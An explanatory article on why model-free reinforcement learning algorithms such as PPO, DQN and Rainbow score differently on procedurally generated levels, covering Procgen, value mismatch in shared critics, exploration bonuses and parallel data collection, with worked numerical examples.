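# Comparing reinforcement learning algorithms when every training episode uses a new level

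## Reinforcement learning on levels that change every episode

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The agent acts on an environment, such as a game or a simulated robot. Many of the environments researchers now use to compare learning algorithms generate a new layout for every attempt, which makes the scores harder to interpret. An established algorithm may do badly because it cannot do the task, or for reasons that have little to do with the algorithm.

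In a simple example, an agent steers a mouse through a small maze towards a piece of cheese. At each moment the agent receives an observation, here a picture of the maze, and picks one of four moves. Each move is one environment step, the usual unit for measuring how much training an algorithm has had. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of 1, and every other step earns 0. An episode is one whole attempt, which ends when the mouse reaches the cheese or time runs out.

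The return is the sum of the rewards, usually with later rewards counted for less: G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024) shows in *Reinforcement Learning* that this discounting can be mild. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so reaching it by a shorter route gives a slightly higher return.

A policy is the agent's rule for acting, which assigns a probability to each move in each situation. Suppose the mouse is at a fork where left leads to the cheese and right leads to a dead end too deep to get back from in time. If the current policy turns left 70% of the time, the expected return from the fork, without discounting, is 0.7. This is the fork's value under that policy. The agent has to learn to predict this value from experience. The prediction is called the value estimate, and the part of the program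 that produces it is called the critic. An action value is the expected return after a particular move, here 1 for left and 0 for right.

### How PPO, DQN and Rainbow learn

Model-based algorithms learn to predict which state and reward follow each action, then plan with those predictions, for instance by searching ahead. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu et al., 2013) describes a model-free algorithm as one that solves the task directly from samples of the environment, without constructing an estimate of the environment itself. In a maze, such an algorithm learns how good it is to be at a fork, or which way to turn there, but not where the corridors lead. Murphy notes that model-free methods may need a great many interactions to find a good policy. Researchers often use model-free algorithms as the baseline against which they measure a new algorithm.

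Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy itself. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes a version in which several workers (copies of the environment running in parallel) each play a fixed number of steps with the current policy. The algorithm then computes an advantage A for every action, which is roughly the return that followed minus the value estimate. At the fork, where the value estimate is 0.7, a left turn that ends at the cheese has an advantage of 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and a right turn has 0 − 0.7 = −0.7. The update makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, which is the core of all policy-gradient methods.

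PPO goes over the same batch of data several times, and without some restraint the policy could drift far from the one that collected the batch. The algorithm therefore tracks the ratio ρ between an action's new probability and its old one, and maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A),

where "clip" holds ρ within the stated limits. With ε = 0.2, the formula gives no further credit for raising the probability of a left turn from 0.7 beyond 0.84 in one round. An optional extra term, the entropy bonus, favours policies that keep some randomness, so the mouse goes on trying the right turn now and then. After the update PPO discards the batch and collects fresh data with the new policy.

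Mnih and colleagues' Deep Q-Network (DQN) learns action values and uses them to choose actions. At the fork, its policy is to take the move with the highest predicted return. It stores each transition (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay memory that holds the most recent million frames of play. After every step, it draws a random batch of 32 stored transitions and moves its prediction Q(s, a) for each towards the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward received plus the discounted best return it currently predicts from the next state s′. Repeated updates spread the value of the cheese backwards from the square beside it to the one before, and eventually to the fork. An agent that always took the best-looking move might never find a better one, so DQN picks a random action with probability ε (a different ε from PPO's), which Mnih and colleagues lowered from 1 to 0.1 over the first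 million frames. Unlike PPO, which depends on recent data from its own policy, DQN can learn from old experience produced by a different, partly random policy.

Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017), in *Rainbow*, combined DQN with six existing improvements:

- Double Q-learning counters DQN's tendency to overestimate action values.
- Prioritized replay draws more often the transitions on which the prediction was furthest off.
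- A dueling network estimates the value of a state separately from the advantage of each action.
- Multi-step targets add up several real rewards (three, in the final agent) before relying on a prediction.
- Distributional learning predicts the spread of possible returns and not only their mean.
- Noisy networks put random noise into the network's weights, which varies the predictions and hence the actions.

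The noise replaces DQN's random moves. Rainbow always takes the action that currently looks best, and the network can learn to reduce the noise at different rates in different situations. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Rainbow's six changes to DQN as fixes for different weaknesses. Comparing with plain DQN is therefore a weaker test of model-free learning than comparing with Rainbow, at least where those weaknesses matter.

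### Levels from a generator

So far the mouse has had only one maze. In a procedurally generated environment, a program builds each level from a number called the level seed. *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) uses this definition and says that levels can differ in layout, appearance and dynamics. The same seed always produces the same level, so an experimenter can return to it later.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) presents Procgen, a benchmark built at OpenAI that includes a maze game much like the example. The game's generator picks a maze size between 3×3 and 25×25 and lays out the passages with Kruskal's algorithm, a standard way of connecting all the points of a grid without loops. Each episode starts in a maze that the generator has either just built or picked from a set. The rules and any skill at reading a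 maze from a picture carry over from one maze to the next, but a memorised route does not. Researchers now use procedural generation well beyond grid games. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists physics engines and three-dimensional worlds among the examples.

Earlier work relied heavily on the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari 2600 games for testing agents. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) point out that almost every game starts in the same state and that the same sequence of actions always leads to the same outcome. An agent can therefore score well by memorising a sequence. They demonstrated this with a crude algorithm, the Brute, which stores every history of play it has visited and follows the best one found so far, with an occasional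 random deviation. The Brute beat DQN in two of five games. In one of them, Asterix, it averaged 6,909 points to DQN's 3,501. They then introduced "sticky actions", where at each step the environment has a 0.25 probability of ignoring the new action and repeating the previous one. With sticky actions, the Brute's average in Asterix fell to 308 points, while DQN's fell only to 3,123.

Sticky actions stop an agent from relying on a memorised sequence of actions, but they don't change the level. Cobbe and colleagues consider the remedy superficial because the agent still meets nearly identical states over and over. *GriddlyJS* (Bamford, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) calls these fixed-level environments singletons.

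One formula captures the difference. Let z stand for a level, and let J_z(π) be the expected return of policy π in that level. The agent's objective is

J(π) = E_z[J_z(π)],

the expected return averaged over levels, each weighted by how often the generator produces it. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023) states the same objective with the word "context" in place of "level": the environment draws a context at the start of each episode, and in generated games the context is the seed. A fixed-level environment is the special case with a single z, where the average disappears.

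Policies with the same average return J can perform very differently on particular kinds of levels. If half of all mazes are small and half are large, a policy that solves any maze half the time has J = 0.5, and so does a policy that always solves the small ones and never the large ones. Experimenters also can't compute J exactly when the generator can supply practically endless levels, so they publish the mean return over as many episodes as they had time to run.

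### The Procgen benchmark

Procgen consists of 16 games, each with its own generator. They include Maze, platform games such as CoinRun, a side-scrolling shooter called StarPilot, and Heist, in which the player needs coloured keys to open the locks in front of a gem. In every game, the agent sees a 64×64-pixel colour image and chooses among 15 actions. The generators control the layout, the artwork, and where and when objects appear. Cobbe and colleagues provided two difficulty settings and intended the easy one for groups with less computing power.

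| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Training budget, in environment steps | 25 million | 200 million |
| Training levels, when testing generalisation | 200 | 500 |
| Workers for PPO | 64 | 256 |
| Steps per worker between updates | 256 | 256 |
| Graphics-processor time per game with PPO | about 3 hours | about 24 hours |

On the easy setting, PPO collects 64 × 256 = 16,384 steps before each round of updates, so the full budget allows about 1,500 rounds.

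The benchmark supports two kinds of experiment. Experimenters can train and test an algorithm on the full range of levels to measure how quickly it learns, or train it on the limited set in the table and test it on held-out levels to measure generalisation. The generalisation gap is the difference between the scores on the training levels and the held-out levels.

Researchers hold out different levels for testing. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) trains on levels 0 to 199 and tests on an unlimited stream from level 200 onwards. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, also trains on 200 levels but tests on a fixed set of 100 starting at level 1000.

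To combine results from games with different scoring, Cobbe and colleagues rescale each return R to (R − R_min)/(R_max − R_min). For Maze on the easy setting, R_min is 5 and R_max is 10, so a mean return of 8 becomes 0.6. They got R_min from a policy trained with the picture masked out, to measure the return an agent can get without seeing the game.

"Easy" and "hard" each describe a whole range of levels, and the difficulty of individual levels varies widely within both settings by design. It is nearly impossible to get lost in a 3×3 maze, while a 25×25 maze may need a long and exact route. On the hard setting of Maze, the masked policy still earns about 4 of a possible 10 points, presumably because many mazes are small enough to solve by wandering. A few levels may have no solution, although Cobbe and colleagues believe that more than 99% of the levels in each game can be solved.

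### One gap, four explanations

Suppose a research group tests a new method on held-out mazes, and it reaches the cheese in 60% of them. The baseline, a model-free algorithm such as PPO or DQN, reaches it in 40%. The model-free algorithm may lack something that the new method has, but three other explanations also fit these results.

The gap between the algorithms' scores may be noise. Each percentage comes from a limited number of runs, test episodes and mazes. A run is one complete training of one algorithm with one training seed, the number that fixes the network's initial weights and the other random choices during training. Different training seeds or mazes would change the scores. The model-free algorithm may have had unlucky initial weights or a larger share of 25×25 mazes.

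The older method may also have scored lower because training was too short. Experimenters choose how many environment steps to train for, and an algorithm that is at 40% when training stops may still be improving. Ten million steps might be ample for memorizing one maze but far too few for learning to solve mazes in general. If training was too short, the experiment shows that the new method learns faster, but not that the older one is incapable of learning the task.

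Differences in data collection could also produce the gap. For example, the new method may have collected experience from 64 workers at once while the baseline played in a single copy of the game. Even with the same number of environment steps, the new method would then see dozens of mazes in every batch, while the baseline would work through them one after another. Running the baseline with 64 workers might close much of the gap without changing its learning rule.

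The remaining possibility is algorithmic failure, where the algorithm falls short by more than noise can explain, even with an adequate budget and matched data collection. For example, Procgen has variants of Maze and several other games that show the agent only a small patch around itself, and Cobbe and colleagues report that agents can solve those levels reliably only by using memory. A policy that responds only to the current image has no record of which corridors it has already tried, however long it trains.

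The explanations can also combine. Unlucky seeds might account for a few of the 20 points, a short budget for some more, and the algorithm for only the rest. Experimenters can't observe the algorithm's share directly, so they have to limit how much the other three explanations could contribute and see how much of the gap is left.

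## Why changing levels make model-free learning harder

Changing the level every episode makes scores noisier. It also makes learning harder, which more careful measurement can't fix. An agent may learn more slowly, or learn nothing, on a game it masters when the level stays the same. Around 2020, researchers began to measure this effect by keeping the game the same and varying only the levels available for training.

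### Three early experiments

Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels in each Procgen game, using the easy setting. Every episode began on the first level. An agent that completed a level moved on to the next, and any failure ended the episode, much as in an Atari game. Agents rarely got past the 20th level in any game, but in most games they became competent at the first several. Judged by training scores alone, they would have appeared to be learning to play.

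For the test, the experimenters put the levels in random order. The scores collapsed, even though the rules, artwork and controls stayed the same. The agents had learned almost nothing about the game's levels in general, so their skill must have been tied to the levels they had practised.

The same group then varied the number of training levels from 100 to 100,000. They trained PPO for 200 million steps on each set and tested the agents on held-out levels. Agents overfitted the small sets badly in almost every game, and closing the generalisation gap took as many as 10,000 training levels.

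In many games, the training score fell as levels were added, but only up to a threshold, beyond which it rose. The rise was surprising because the total number of training steps was fixed, so more levels meant less practice on each: about 2 million steps per level in a set of 100, and only 2,000 in a set of 100,000. Training scores also commonly fall when a program learns from a larger set of labelled examples. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum, in which what an agent learns on one training level helps it on the others once it starts to generalise. The difficulty added by variation therefore doesn't simply grow with the number of levels.

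Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020), in *RIDE*, compared fixed and changing levels on tasks where reward is rare. They used MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds with rooms, doors and keys. All their agents learned with IMPALA, an algorithm that trains a policy and a critic on experience from many workers. Some also received an exploration bonus, an extra reward meant to draw the agent into unfamiliar places:

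- A count-based bonus pays more for states the agent has seldom visited.
- Random network distillation (RND) trains one network to imitate another whose weights are random, and pays a bonus where the imitation is poor, which tends to be in unfamiliar states.
- The intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) pays a bonus where the agent's prediction of the next state is wrong.

Plain IMPALA, the count-based agent and the RND agent all solved a maze task called ObstructedMaze2Dlh when every episode used the same maze, but failed when the maze changed every episode.

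In a second comparison, Raileanu and Rocktäschel removed the task's reward and trained agents on bonuses alone, including their own bonus, RIDE. They trained the agents for 50 million frames in mazes of ten rooms, with 200 steps per episode, and recorded the furthest room each one reached.

| Bonus | Same maze every episode | New maze every episode |
|---|---|---|
| Count-based | 9th room | 4th room |
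| RND | 9th room | 3rd room |
| ICM | 6th room | 2nd room |
| RIDE | 10th room | 10th room |

A count-based bonus can guide an agent only if some states are more familiar than others. When every maze is new, almost every state is new too, if only because the walls have a different texture. The bonus is then about the same everywhere, so it doesn't direct the agent toward any particular state.

RIDE pays instead for actions that change the agent's surroundings. It computes

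‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ / √N(s′),

where φ is a learned summary of the state, s and s′ are the states before and after the action, and N counts visits to s′ within the current episode only. In one seven-room maze, opening a door earned an average bonus of 0.049, against 0.018 for moving forward and 0.007 for turning. RND paid about 0.003 for all of them. Opening doors is a good idea in any maze, so the habit survives a change of level.

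### One critic for many levels

Exploration bonuses matter mainly where reward is scarce. PPO and other policy-gradient methods that use a critic can face a different difficulty even when rewards are plentiful. PPO compares the return with a value estimate. This comparison is fair in a single maze, but it may not be fair across many mazes, because two situations that look alike can have quite different values.

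Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, give an example from Ninja, a Procgen platform game in which the agent earns 10 points for reaching a goal that is always to the right. Two levels start with equivalent views, apart from the background, and the best move in both is to go right. A trained PPO agent finishes one in 24 steps and the other in 50. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the opening view is worth 7.9 in the short level and 6.1 in the long one. With γ = 0.999, a common setting in Procgen experiments, the values are 9.8 and 9.5, so length alone makes little difference. The values differ much more when the agent usually succeeds in one level and fails in the other.

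Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, worked out what this does to learning. Let V_z(s) be the expected return from state s in level z under the current policy. A critic that doesn't know the level has to give a single prediction for s. If it learns by minimising squared error, its best prediction is the average

V̄(s) = Σ_z q_z(s) V_z(s),

where q_z(s) is the probability that an agent seeing s is in level z. The value mismatch is the difference between the two:

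e_z(s) = V_z(s) − V̄(s).

It is positive in levels better than average from that state and negative in worse ones. More data won't remove it, because V̄(s) is the correct prediction for the critic's task.

The mismatch passes straight into the advantage. If G is the return that followed an action, then

G − V̄(s) = [G − V_z(s)] + e_z(s).

The left side is the advantage with a shared critic, and the bracketed term is what the advantage would be if the critic knew the level. Sharing the critic makes every action's advantage too high in easy levels and too low in hard ones.

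The size of the mismatch depends on how well the critic's input identifies the level. A picture of an entire maze shows which maze it is, so a perfect critic given that picture would have no mismatch. In a game that shows only the agent's immediate surroundings, even a perfect critic may have to average over levels that look the same from where the agent is.

### A worked example with two levels

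The effect is easiest to follow in a bandit, a task with a single choice. Liu and colleagues use one with three actions and two equally likely levels. The rewards are 1, 0.8 and 0.6 in the easy level and 0.4, 0.2 and 0 in the hard one. The first action is best in both levels.

If the policy picks each action a third of the time, the value is 0.8 in the easy level and 0.2 in the hard one. A shared critic predicts 0.5 for both, so the mismatch is +0.3 in the easy level and −0.3 in the hard one.

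| Level | Action | Reward | Advantage with the level's own value | Advantage with the shared value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Best | 1.0 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Easy | Middle | 0.8 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Easy | Worst | 0.6 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Hard | Best | 0.4 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Hard | Middle | 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Hard | Worst | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.5 |

With the shared critic, the worst action in the easy level has a positive advantage and the best action in the hard level has a negative one, so updates make the worst action more likely and the best action less likely. If the agent draws the hard level and chooses the best action, an update with a step size of 0.5 lowers that action's probability from 0.333 to 0.322. With the level's own value in place of the shared critic, the same experience would have raised it to 0.356.

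The errors cancel on average. Across the two levels, the best action's shared advantages of +0.5 and −0.1 average +0.2, the same as with the level-specific critic. The middle action averages 0 and the worst −0.2 under both critics. The averages match for any current policy in the bandit because the errors, weighted by how often each level occurs, add up to zero. Liu and colleagues also prove that, for any fixed step size, the probability of choosing the best action approaches 1 in both versions.

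The versions reach the same result by different paths because the agent updates on individual samples rather than on their average. At each step it draws one level, tries one action and updates its policy on the result, and the new policy determines what it tries next. With level-specific values, every update after some point raises the probability of the best action, whereas with the shared value some updates still lower it no matter how long training continues.

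This problem persists as the policy improves. When the policy almost always picks the best action, the level values are close to 1 and 0.4, and the shared value is close to 0.7. The best action in the hard level then has an advantage of about −0.3, compared with −0.1 at the start. In the long run, nearly every visit to the hard level produces an update that makes the best action less likely, and these make up about half of all updates. The policy still converges because a softmax policy (the usual way to turn a network's scores into probabilities) barely changes when it samples an action that is already almost certain. An experiment with a finite budget may stop long before these updates become harmless.

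PPO differs from the bandit in ways that can weaken the effect. It averages over many samples before each update, and most implementations compute advantages with generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which mixes observed rewards with the critic's own later predictions. If the critic's predictions are too low by the same amount throughout an episode, much of the error cancels when GAE compares one prediction with the next. Liu and colleagues derive a formula for the remaining error. With their Procgen settings (γ = 0.999 and a GAE mixing parameter of 0.95), a constant error shrinks to about 2% of its size at steps far from the end of an episode. More of the error remains near the end, where no later prediction is available to cancel it, and wherever the error changes from step to step. Experiments are needed to tell whether the remaining error is large enough to matter in a real game.

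### Giving the critic a level index

If the shared value causes the problem, giving the critic the current level's identity should help. Liu and colleagues gave the critic an arbitrary index number for each training level and left the policy's inputs unchanged. They tried a multihead critic, which has a separate output layer for each level on top of a shared network, and FiLM, which rescales and shifts the shared network's features by amounts learned for each level. After training, they discarded the critic and its index, so the policy received no extra information on unseen levels.

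The first test of the idea used CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. One level had a gravity of 10 and the other 50, and the observation didn't include gravity. The shared critic's prediction settled between the two true values, and the average advantage in the high-gravity level stayed negative. Early in training, the multihead critic fit the high-gravity level less well than the shared critic, because each output layer learned only from its own level's data. It then caught up, and its agent's return rose close to the maximum of 200, while the return of the shared critic's agent stayed lower and varied more between runs.

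Two controls support the explanation. When both levels had the same gravity, the index made no systematic difference. When the experimenters kept the two output layers but sent all the data to the first, the agent did about as well as with the shared critic. The gain therefore depended both on using the level information and on the levels having different gravity.

BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot, was a harder test. The training set contained 100 terrains, 90 of them with obstacles such as stumps, pits and stairs. On 100 unseen terrains, the mean return rose from 90.7 with the shared critic to 155.6 with FiLM and 190.4 with the multihead design. Performance with the shared critic plateaued, and making that critic about five times larger didn't help. Giving the index to the policy as well made performance collapse on both training and unseen terrains.

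On Procgen, Liu and colleagues trained on 200 levels of each game for 25 million steps, with ten training seeds per method, and tested on 600 unseen levels. Averaged over the 16 games, normalised return rose by 21.2% with FiLM and by 40.8% with the multihead critic. The multihead critic beat the shared one in 14 games and fell slightly behind in Heist and Plunder. A few large gains raise the average. The return more than doubled in CaveFlyer and BossFight, while the median gain was about 25%.

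These percentages are relative to the shared critic's score, which was sometimes very low. In Maze, the shared critic's agent averaged 1.23 points out of 10 on unseen levels and the multihead agent 1.49. This 21% improvement is weak evidence of progress at solving mazes, because both scores are far below the 4 or 5 points that Cobbe and colleagues' masked policy gets without seeing the maze. One likely reason for the low scores is that the test used only the policy's most probable action, so an agent that walked into a dead end could repeat the same useless move until time ran out.

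The training set may also have enlarged the effect. Half of the 200 levels came from Procgen's easy setting and half from the hard one, so difficulty varied more than in the standard protocol, which uses one setting at a time. The method also requires levels to repeat. If every episode uses a new level, each level index appears only once, so the critic can't learn from it and the mismatch remains.

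### The earlier explanation: variance

Singh and Zheng had proposed a remedy that needs no index. Singh and Zheng (2020), in *Dynamic Value Estimation for Single-Task Multi-Scene Reinforcement Learning*, start from the same observation, that a shared critic averages over levels with different values, but they describe the harm as extra variance. A policy-gradient method estimates the direction of improvement from a sample of experience. The more the advantages in the sample scatter, the less reliable the estimate. They split the scatter into a part that would remain with a perfect level-specific critic and a part due to the critic's error. For a critic that predicts the shared average, this amounts to

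E[(G − V̄)²] = E[(G − V_z)²] + E[e_z²].

In the two-level bandit with a uniform policy, the left side is 0.117. Of this, 0.027 would remain with level-specific values and 0.090 comes from the mismatch, so sharing the critic causes more than three quarters of the scatter.

To see how values differ between real levels, Singh and Zheng froze a partly trained policy and fitted a separate critic to each of 50 CoinRun levels. For a given game image, the 50 values formed several clusters, but an ordinary critic with a memory of the episode captured only one main cluster. They then built a critic that predicts several candidate values and weights them by what has happened so far in the episode, a method they call dynamic value estimation. This way, the agent can infer roughly what kind of level it is in from the episode alone.

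They trained on 500 levels for 200 million steps in total and averaged four runs. The mean return rose from 7.75 to 9.16 in CoinRun and from 6.82 to 9.02 in CaveFlyer, but fell from 6.61 to 6.52 in Jumper. A control critic with a similar number of extra parameters helped little or not at all. In a later version, Singh and Zheng (2021), in *Sparse Attention Guided Dynamic Value Estimation for Single-Task Multi-Scene Reinforcement Learning*, encouraged the critic to rely on one candidate at a time, and the scores rose further, to 9.62 in CoinRun and 11.57 in CaveFlyer.

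Both groups want the critic to distinguish between levels, but they disagree about why that helps. Singh and Zheng argue that the level-specific value is the best quantity to subtract from the return because it minimises the variance of the policy gradient. Their proof assumes that the size of the policy's gradient is independent of the action values. Liu and colleagues drop this assumption. Rare actions produce larger gradients than common ones, so the quantity that minimises variance gives rare actions more weight and generally differs from the level's value.

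They then show that minimising variance can slow learning. In another bandit, the rewards are 1, 0.8 and 0 in the easy level and half that in the hard one, and the policy starts with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The easy level's value is 0.82, so the second-best action, with a reward of 0.8, has a slightly negative advantage. Subtracting the variance-minimising quantity, 0.704, gives that action a positive advantage and reinforces it. After 1,000 updates, the average probability of the best action was 0.9998 when the agent subtracted the level's value and 0.9777 when it subtracted the variance-minimising quantity. In 2.2% of the runs that used the variance-minimising quantity, the second-best action was still the most probable.

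This example shows that lower variance can't be the full reason why level-specific values help. It doesn't show that variance is unimportant in practice, because Liu and colleagues chose the example, with its very large step size of 10, to make this point. Their Procgen experiment also suggests that variance isn't the full reason. Every batch held 51,200 steps, with 256 from each of the 200 levels, and the index still raised the average score. If variance were the only problem, such large and evenly mixed batches might have left less to gain, although the experiment didn't vary the batch size.

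Variance may matter more for algorithms that don't subtract a value estimate. In the first bandit, DQN would learn average action values of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, which rank the actions correctly, so this form of mismatch wouldn't harm it. But Rainbow, which builds on DQN, learned almost nothing on Procgen with its default settings. It improved when Cobbe and colleagues averaged its gradients over eight workers. They suspected that the variety of levels had made the gradients too noisy.

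### Critics that memorise

A third explanation is that the critic overfits its training data. Moon, Lee and Song (2022) point out in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that, for a fixed number of steps, training on more levels gives the critic fewer samples from each. The critic may then memorise the states it has seen and predict badly for others, even within the same levels.

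They measured this with a metric called stiffness. For a pair of states, they computed the change to the critic's weights that would improve its prediction for each state, then took the cosine of the angle between the two changes. A value near 1 means a correction for one state also helps the other, and a low value means the critic is learning each state more or less separately. They trained agents with Phasic Policy Gradient, a relative of PPO that keeps the critic in a separate network. The critic's stiffness fell as the number of training levels rose towards 200.

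Moon and colleagues tested two ways of restraining the critic. One shortened its horizon by lowering γ from 0.999 to 0.995, and the other penalised large value estimates. Each raised average training and test scores across the Procgen games, although in BigFish the predicted values levelled off too early. Their own algorithm, which updates the critic less often but on more data each time, improved performance without permanently holding the predictions down.

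This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, who improved results by letting the critic treat every level differently. But in Raileanu and Fergus's Ninja example, a critic can tell the short level from the long one only by irrelevant details such as the colour of the background. If the policy and the critic share a network, as they usually do in agents that learn from images, the policy can come to depend on those details too and then do badly on levels with other backgrounds. Raileanu and Fergus therefore give the critic its own network and train the policy's network to predict advantages, which depend less on how long the level is.

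On this view, a critic with more level-specific knowledge might be expected to harm a policy that shares its image network. But the Procgen agents of Liu and colleagues shared an image network between policy and critic, and still improved on unseen levels. Perhaps with an explicit level index, the shared network doesn't need to recognise levels by their backgrounds. This would reconcile the results, but it is a guess. Value mismatch and memorisation can also occur together, since a critic may average over some states that it can't tell apart and memorise others.

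### A hidden flaw or an unsuited setup

An algorithm may score low on changing levels because it never learned what it appeared to learn on fixed ones. The fixed-sequence experiment and an earlier study of the game Zelda both support this explanation. In Zelda, the player has to find a key and a door while avoiding enemies. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, trained agents with A2C, a simpler relative of PPO. An agent trained on one level averaged 6.97 out of a possible 8 points there. But it had only learned a way through that level. On another level made by the same designers, it averaged −0.45, while random moves earned 0.17.

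The score can also be low because the new task is harder and the training setup doesn't suit it. In Frogs, a version of the arcade game Frogger, Justesen and colleagues trained A2C on generated levels of full difficulty for 40 million steps, and it won none of the test levels at that difficulty. They then trained it for the same number of steps, but started with the easiest levels, raising the difficulty slightly after each win and lowering it after each loss. This time it won 57% of the full-difficulty test levels. With only the first experiment, a researcher might have concluded that A2C can't learn the game.

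This schedule did not always work. In Boulderdash, where the player collects gems while dodging falling boulders, agents began to fail when the difficulty reached 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, so they trained only on easy levels. They averaged 4.86 points on the hardest test levels, compared with 8.32 for agents trained at full difficulty throughout. In Frogs, the agents that succeeded on generated levels did not win any of the human-designed ones.

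Both readings can be true of the same algorithm. Fixed levels made some agents look more capable than they were, so a drop in score on changing levels is partly a correction. But several failures disappeared when researchers kept the policy's learning rule and changed the order of the levels, the exploration bonus or the information given to the critic. IMPALA failed in the changing MiniGrid mazes but succeeded with RIDE's exploration bonus. PPO did better on unseen terrain once its critic could tell the training terrains apart.

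The bonus and the critic are part of the agent, so it is fair to say that PPO with an ordinary shared critic did worse than a variant with a better one. But those scores don't show that model-free learning can't handle changing levels, since the better variant is model-free too. The handicap from value mismatch may also be temporary. In the bandit, the agent with the shared critic eventually reaches the same policy, so a gap at a fixed training budget could reflect slow learning that more steps would fix.

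## Parallel and single-worker data collection

Part of the performance gap between two algorithms can come from a difference in the number of workers they use, even when both take the same number of environment steps.

Adding workers can change three things:

- **Coverage** is the range of start states, levels and situations in the data behind each update.
- **Gradient noise** is the error in an update that comes from estimating it on a limited sample. Averaging over more levels reduces it.
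- **The exploration policy** decides how often, and in what way, the agent tries actions it doesn't currently prefer. With many workers, each can follow a different one.

Raising the number of workers often changes more than one thing at once, and an experimenter can't tell from the score alone which change helped.

### How many levels one batch contains

Suppose PPO collects batches of 1,024 steps in a game where every episode lasts 256 steps and starts a new level. Let N be the number of workers, K the number of steps each one plays between updates, and H the length of an episode. If the workers are at random points in their episodes, each begins its K steps in some level, and each of the K − 1 transitions to a further step has a 1/H chance of crossing into a new level. The expected number of levels in the batch is therefore

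N(1 + (K − 1)/H).

With 8 workers, this gives 8 × (1 + 127/256), or about 12 levels, and with 128 workers it gives 128 × (1 + 7/256), or about 132.

| Workers | Steps per worker | Levels in the batch | Average steps per level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 5 | 205 |
| 8 | 128 | 12 | 86 |
| 128 | 8 | 132 | 8 |

All three setups start new levels at the same rate, four per batch (1,024 steps per batch / 256 steps per episode), so adding workers doesn't increase the number of levels the agent sees over the whole run. It does spread each level across more updates. An episode spans two or three batches with 8 workers, and 32 or 33 batches with 128 workers, because each of the 128 collects only eight steps per batch.

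Spreading a batch over more levels reduces noise because steps from the same level share whatever is peculiar to that level. Value mismatch is one example, though GAE removes much of it. Suppose every step in a level has the same error, and the errors have a standard deviation of σ across levels. The average over 8 equally represented levels has a standard deviation of σ/√8, or 0.35σ. Over 128 levels it is 0.09σ, four times smaller with no increase in batch size. Noise that varies independently from step to step is the same in both setups, because both average it over 1,024 steps.

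Splitting a batch among many parallel workers shortens each rollout, the unbroken run of steps that one worker adds to the batch. PPO has to rely on the critic to estimate the return after the rollout ends. With the usual Procgen settings for γ and GAE, the first eight prediction errors carry only about 34% of the weight that GAE would give to errors over a long future, and an eight-step rollout leaves out the rest.

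The table's figures also apply only when the workers are at different points in their episodes. If they all start together and every episode has the same length, the batches from 8 and 128 workers contain exactly 8 and 128 levels, and each batch covers only one part of the episode. Bharthulwar, Tao and Su (2025), in *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect on StackCube, a simulated task in which a robot stacks one cube on another in episodes of 100 steps. They trained PPO for 100 million steps with three seeds per setting. With eight-step rollouts, the final reward was 0.62 when the workers started together and 0.74 when their starts were staggered. With rollouts of 16 steps or more, staggering did not improve the reward, and at 32 steps the synchronised workers did slightly better, at 0.79 against 0.75.

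Staggering also made little difference on a humanoid walking task. Bharthulwar and colleagues think this is because the humanoid falls at unpredictable moments, which already puts the workers out of sync. Generated games whose episodes end at irregular times may get the same benefit without staggering. But an experimenter who moves an algorithm to many workers to remove one handicap could introduce another if the rollouts are very short.

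### A3C and the replay memory

Researchers began using parallel workers in deep reinforcement learning partly to make training stable. Consecutive steps resemble each other, and the data shift as the policy changes, so training a network on the steps in order can be unstable. DQN avoids this by drawing random transitions from its replay memory. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) proposed running several copies of the game in parallel instead. At any moment the copies are in different states, so their combined updates are less correlated than those of a single worker.

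Mnih and colleagues used parallel workers both to steady updates and to widen exploration. In their best-known algorithm, asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), each worker plays its own copy of the game and updates a shared network without waiting for the others. A3C needs no replay memory, and it can use policy-gradient updates that depend on recent data from the current policy. Mnih and colleagues also built parallel versions of Q-learning in which each worker had its own rate of random actions, ε, which it redrew from time to time. They found that this variety made learning more robust and generally improved scores through better exploration.

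The 2016 experiments also show that some algorithms gain more from parallel workers than others. On seven Atari games, the experimenters measured how much faster each method reached a fixed score with 16 workers than with one. If the extra workers only supplied data faster, the speed-up could not exceed a factor of 16.

| Method | Speed-up with 16 workers |
|---|---|
| One-step Q-learning | 24.1 |
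| One-step Sarsa | 22.1 |
| n-step Q-learning | 17.2 |
| A3C | 12.5 |

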